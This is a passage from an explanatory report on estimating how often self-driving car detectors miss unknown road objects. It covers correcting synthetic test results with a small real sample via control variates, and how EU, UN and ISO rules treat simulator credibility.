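If a car meets one such object every 10,000 km, misses 18% of them and hits a tenth of those it misses, it crashes about once every 560,000 km, or every 56,000 km if the objects are ten times as common. An anomaly test set can't be used to estimate how common the objects are, because its makers chose how many to include. The share of misses that end in a crash depends on the car's speed, its brakes and any other sensors, such as lidar. This calculation also leaves out crashes caused by false alarms, such as a rear-end collision after the car brakes hard for a shadow.

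### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Giveaway cues make a synthetic test too easy, but other flaws, such as a distorted lane marking, make it too hard. A renderer may also leave out the reflections that would make a dark object visible on a real wet road.

Absurd placement can raise or lower a detector's score. A sofa hanging in front of a house is easy to find for a detector that reacts to anything out of place. Yan and Elger's detector looks for gaps in the road surface, so it would probably miss the sofa, and its score would drop even though the miss reveals no real danger.

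The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a detector has the same miss rate in both tests but misses different objects. A developer who compared only the rates would conclude that the simulator was accurate. A developer who used the simulated misses to choose objects to add to the training data would often choose the wrong ones.

### Correcting a large synthetic test with a small real one

A developer can use synthetic results to estimate a real miss rate without assuming that the simulator is accurate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called control variates. The method requires *n* scenes with both a real and a simulated result, and *k* additional scenes with only a simulated result.

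For each scene, let *F* be the real outcome and *G* the simulated one, with 1 for a missed object and 0 for a detected one. The estimate of the real miss rate is

estimate = average *F* − β × (average *G* in the paired scenes − average *G* in the additional scenes)

The bracket shows whether the paired scenes happened to be harder or easier than usual for the detector in the simulator. The factor β determines how much of that difference to subtract from the real result. A simulator that is always too easy does not bias the estimate, because it lowers both averages of *G* equally. The best value of β is the covariance of *F* and *G* divided by the variance of *G*, multiplied by *k* / (*k* + *n*). With that value, the variance of the estimate is

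variance = (variance of *F* / *n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes. Without the simulator, the variance would be just the first factor. When *k* is much larger than *n*, the second factor is close to 1 − ρ², so the variance shrinks to about that fraction of its original size:

| Correlation between paired outcomes | Variance, compared with real scenes alone | Width of the confidence interval | Real scenes needed to match 1,000 without a simulator |
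|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 58% | 76% | about 580 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% | about 100 |

At a correlation of 0.65, simulation reduces the number of real scenes needed by less than half, however many simulated scenes the developer adds. At 0.95, it reduces the number by about 90%, but only with enough simulated scenes. With just ten simulated scenes for each real one, the variance would be 18% of the original instead of 10%.

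#### A worked example

Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 real objects and 100 of their simulated copies, and that 98 of the objects are missed in both. The correlation is then 0.65. The detector also misses 8% of the objects in 100,000 additional simulated scenes. The best β is about 0.86, so the estimated miss rate is

20% − 0.86 × (10% − 8%) = 18.3%

The 95% confidence interval narrows from about ±2.5 percentage points with only the real scenes to ±1.9. The simulator alone would have given a miss rate of 8%, less than half the corrected figure.

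In this example, the simulated objects are too easy to find, which limits how much the simulator can help. When a detector misses 20% of the real objects but only 10% of the simulated ones, the correlation cannot exceed 0.67, even if every simulated miss matches a real one. If giveaway cues let the detector find every simulated object, *G* is always zero and the simulated results add no information.

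#### Not the correlation between rankings

The correlation in the formula is for one detector over many paired scenes. The rank correlation between two test sets, such as the 0.65 between Static and Lost and Found in 2019, is calculated over many methods, so using it in the formula would be a mistake. Two tests can rank detectors identically even if each detector misses different objects in the two tests, and then the simulated outcome for a scene predicts little about the real one. Static and Lost and Found cannot provide the correlation the formula needs, because no image in one is a copy of an image in the other.

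The correlation also differs from the share of objects with the same outcome in both tests. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the objects in reality and 5% in simulation, and the outcomes agree for 95% of objects. Only half of the objects missed in reality are also missed in simulation, so the correlation is 0.47 and the variance would fall only to 78% of its original value. The better the detector, the weaker high agreement is as evidence of a high correlation, since most of the agreement comes from easy objects.

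#### Limits of the method

The method estimates averages, so it works for the share of objects missed or the share of normal pixels flagged at a fixed threshold. It does not work directly for an AP calculated from all the pixels in a dataset, because that is not an average over scenes. It can also compare two detectors if *F* and *G* stand for the difference between their outcomes in each scene. A small real sample could then correct a ranking of detectors based on synthetic data, as well as a miss rate.

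Both the paired and the additional scenes must also be a fair sample of the roads in question. If engineers stage all the real objects in quiet car parks, the estimate applies only to quiet car parks. Adding simulated scenes narrows the interval but does not correct for an unrepresentative sample.

Paired scenes with unknown objects are hard to obtain. For ordinary driving, developers can create pairs automatically by replaying recorded trips in a simulator, but these recordings rarely contain unknown objects, such as a sofa on the road. Luo and colleagues also allow looser pairs. A developer could match a real scene with similar simulated ones, or compare average results for a category such as urban driving at night. Looser pairs will usually have a lower correlation. Also, if a detector misses 1% of objects, 200 pairs will contain about two real misses, which is too few to estimate the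 correlation or β reliably.

When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a model to predict the real outcome from the simulated one and from features of the scene, and use its prediction in place of *G*. For road anomalies, the features could include the object's size and the lighting. The pairs used for training cannot also be used in the estimate. If half of the pairs go into training, the correlation has to rise from 0.65 to more than 0.84 for the estimate to be more precise than it was with *G* and all the pairs, assuming a very large number of simulated scenes. Training on pairs from a related setting leaves all the original pairs for the estimate, but it works only if the relationship between simulated and real outcomes holds in both settings.

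Luo and colleagues tested the method on driving data and a four-legged robot, and the uncertainty fell consistently. Their driving experiments concern how the vehicle drives, not whether a camera detects unknown objects. The researchers also stress that estimating an average is only one part of validation, and that developers must separately examine extreme cases and known types of failure.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

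Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they can show regulators that it is credible for the purpose. The rules leave most details, including the required accuracy, to the manufacturer.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. The Commission has amended it since, but the original text already set out how to assess a simulator. Manufacturers must write a "simulation handbook" that covers, among other things:

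- what the simulator can do, its assumptions and its known limitations
- the data and scenarios used to check it against reality
- why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
- how uncertainty in the inputs and models affects the results

The manufacturer must add a safety margin depending on that uncertainty. In the worked example, this could mean using the upper end of the interval, about 20%, instead of the estimate of 18.3%. The approval authority assesses the handbook and may carry out its own physical tests. The assessment also determines the conditions in which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator.

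The regulation lists camera, radar and lidar models among the parts of a simulator that a manufacturer may validate, and detection rate among the possible measures. However, it sets no minimum agreement between simulated and real detection rates. Matching rates would not prove much, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The requirements address unknown objects only indirectly. The vehicle must respond to debris and lost cargo, including an obstacle that appears suddenly, and the definition of operational safety covers hazards from missed and false detections. One physical test checks that the vehicle does not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A vehicle whose detector flags everything unusual could fail this test unless other software classified the object as harmless.

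But the part about simulators does not distinguish between objects the perception system has learned and objects it has not. A manufacturer could show that simulated and real detection rates match for cars and pedestrians and use the same simulator to test lost cargo. The European Commission does require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. This is very hard to show for unknown objects, because a detector may react to an unfamiliar texture in ways that no test with cars would reveal.

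#### The United Nations

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. These countries have six months to object, under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027.

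The other instrument is a Global Technical Regulation, which also involves the United States. It does not apply automatically. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Both rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a leader of the drafting group said that the drafts depend more on this argument, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-fail tests.

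According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to document a simulator's scope, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft does not prescribe a level of realism, only that quality should be proportionate to the risk. London, who works for the simulator company rFpro, thinks the draft avoids a threshold because a simulation's accuracy depends so much on how the user sets it up.

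The UN Regulation also requires the tests to cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors consider simulation, test track and public road together, and the tests must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". Lost cargo is foreseeable as a category, but nobody can list every object that might fall off a lorry. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how many kinds of object are enough, and whether a result on a synthetic fridge is evidence about other bulky objects. None of the provisions that London and Foretellix describe deals with either question.

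The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the draft Global Technical Regulation but criticised its rules on simulation. It said they were too prescriptive, because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff, and that they set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but the second criticism seems fair for unknown objects. Without a benchmark, one manufacturer could test 20 kinds of object and another 2,000, and both could call their coverage reasonable.

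More detailed guidance may help. A draft document explains what evidence the UN rules call for, and a revised version is planned for September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). Participants at a separate workshop in May discussed virtual testing more generally and still had to agree on points including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

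#### ISO standards

ISO, the international standards organisation, has a final draft of guidelines for assessing virtual test environments for automated driving. The draft covers simulations that replay fixed inputs and those that react to the vehicle. But it excludes the validation of individual models, such as sensor models, so a manufacturer cannot use it to judge whether a rendered object is realistic enough for testing a camera-based detector.

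The European Commission used ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, as the basis for its method of judging how critical a simulation tool is. A detector that misses a mattress because it never learned about mattresses has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 fits this problem better because it covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities are insufficient. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the UN rules should align with both standards. Neither standard establishes that a score on a set such as StreetHazards is evidence about a real road, so the manufacturer still has to show this.

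### The case for and against simulated perception tests

Developers argue that road testing alone cannot cover enough situations. An expert quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, says that thousands of kilometres on the same roads contain only a few variations, and that simulation can add extreme conditions. This argument is especially strong for unknown objects because staging them by hand is slow.

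Simulation is also repeatable. A developer can run the old and new versions of a detector on exactly the same scene, so any change in the result comes from the software and not from the light or traffic, which would change between runs on a real road. Developers can change one condition at a time, for example by adding fog to a scene with a lost tyre. They can safely run tests that would be too dangerous in real traffic, such as checking whether the detector misses a tyre at 130 km/h.

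Many of the people who make these arguments sell simulators, but the advantages are real. People mainly disagree about how much the results prove. The expert in the trade magazine also says that a sample of the simulated tests has to be verified with real ones, and that simulators still have trouble with complex roads, weather and materials and need better sensor models. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, which makes chips and driving software, write that purely synthetic simulation has trouble closing the gap to reality, particularly for robots in open, varied surroundings. For this reason, developers increasingly start from recordings of real trips.

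Critics can point to Lim and colleagues' vehicle detectors, whose scores halved on rendered copies of real streets. Whatever caused the loss, the simulated scores could not replace the real ones, even for ordinary cars, buses and trucks, which have plenty of 3D models and real examples.

Other results support using synthetic anomalies to find weaknesses and to separate strong networks from weak ones. Maag and colleagues' detector did almost as well on rendered obstacles as on photographed ones, and Loiseau and colleagues found that networks' results on inpainted anomalies correlated highly with their results on photographed ones.

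These results on synthetic anomalies do not establish a miss rate for real roads. Maag and colleagues compared different objects in different scenes, and Loiseau and colleagues computed their correlation across networks, so neither result can be used in the control-variate formula. No published study of road anomalies seems to report the correlation the formula requires. A manufacturer could measure it with a few hundred paired scenes from a closed road.
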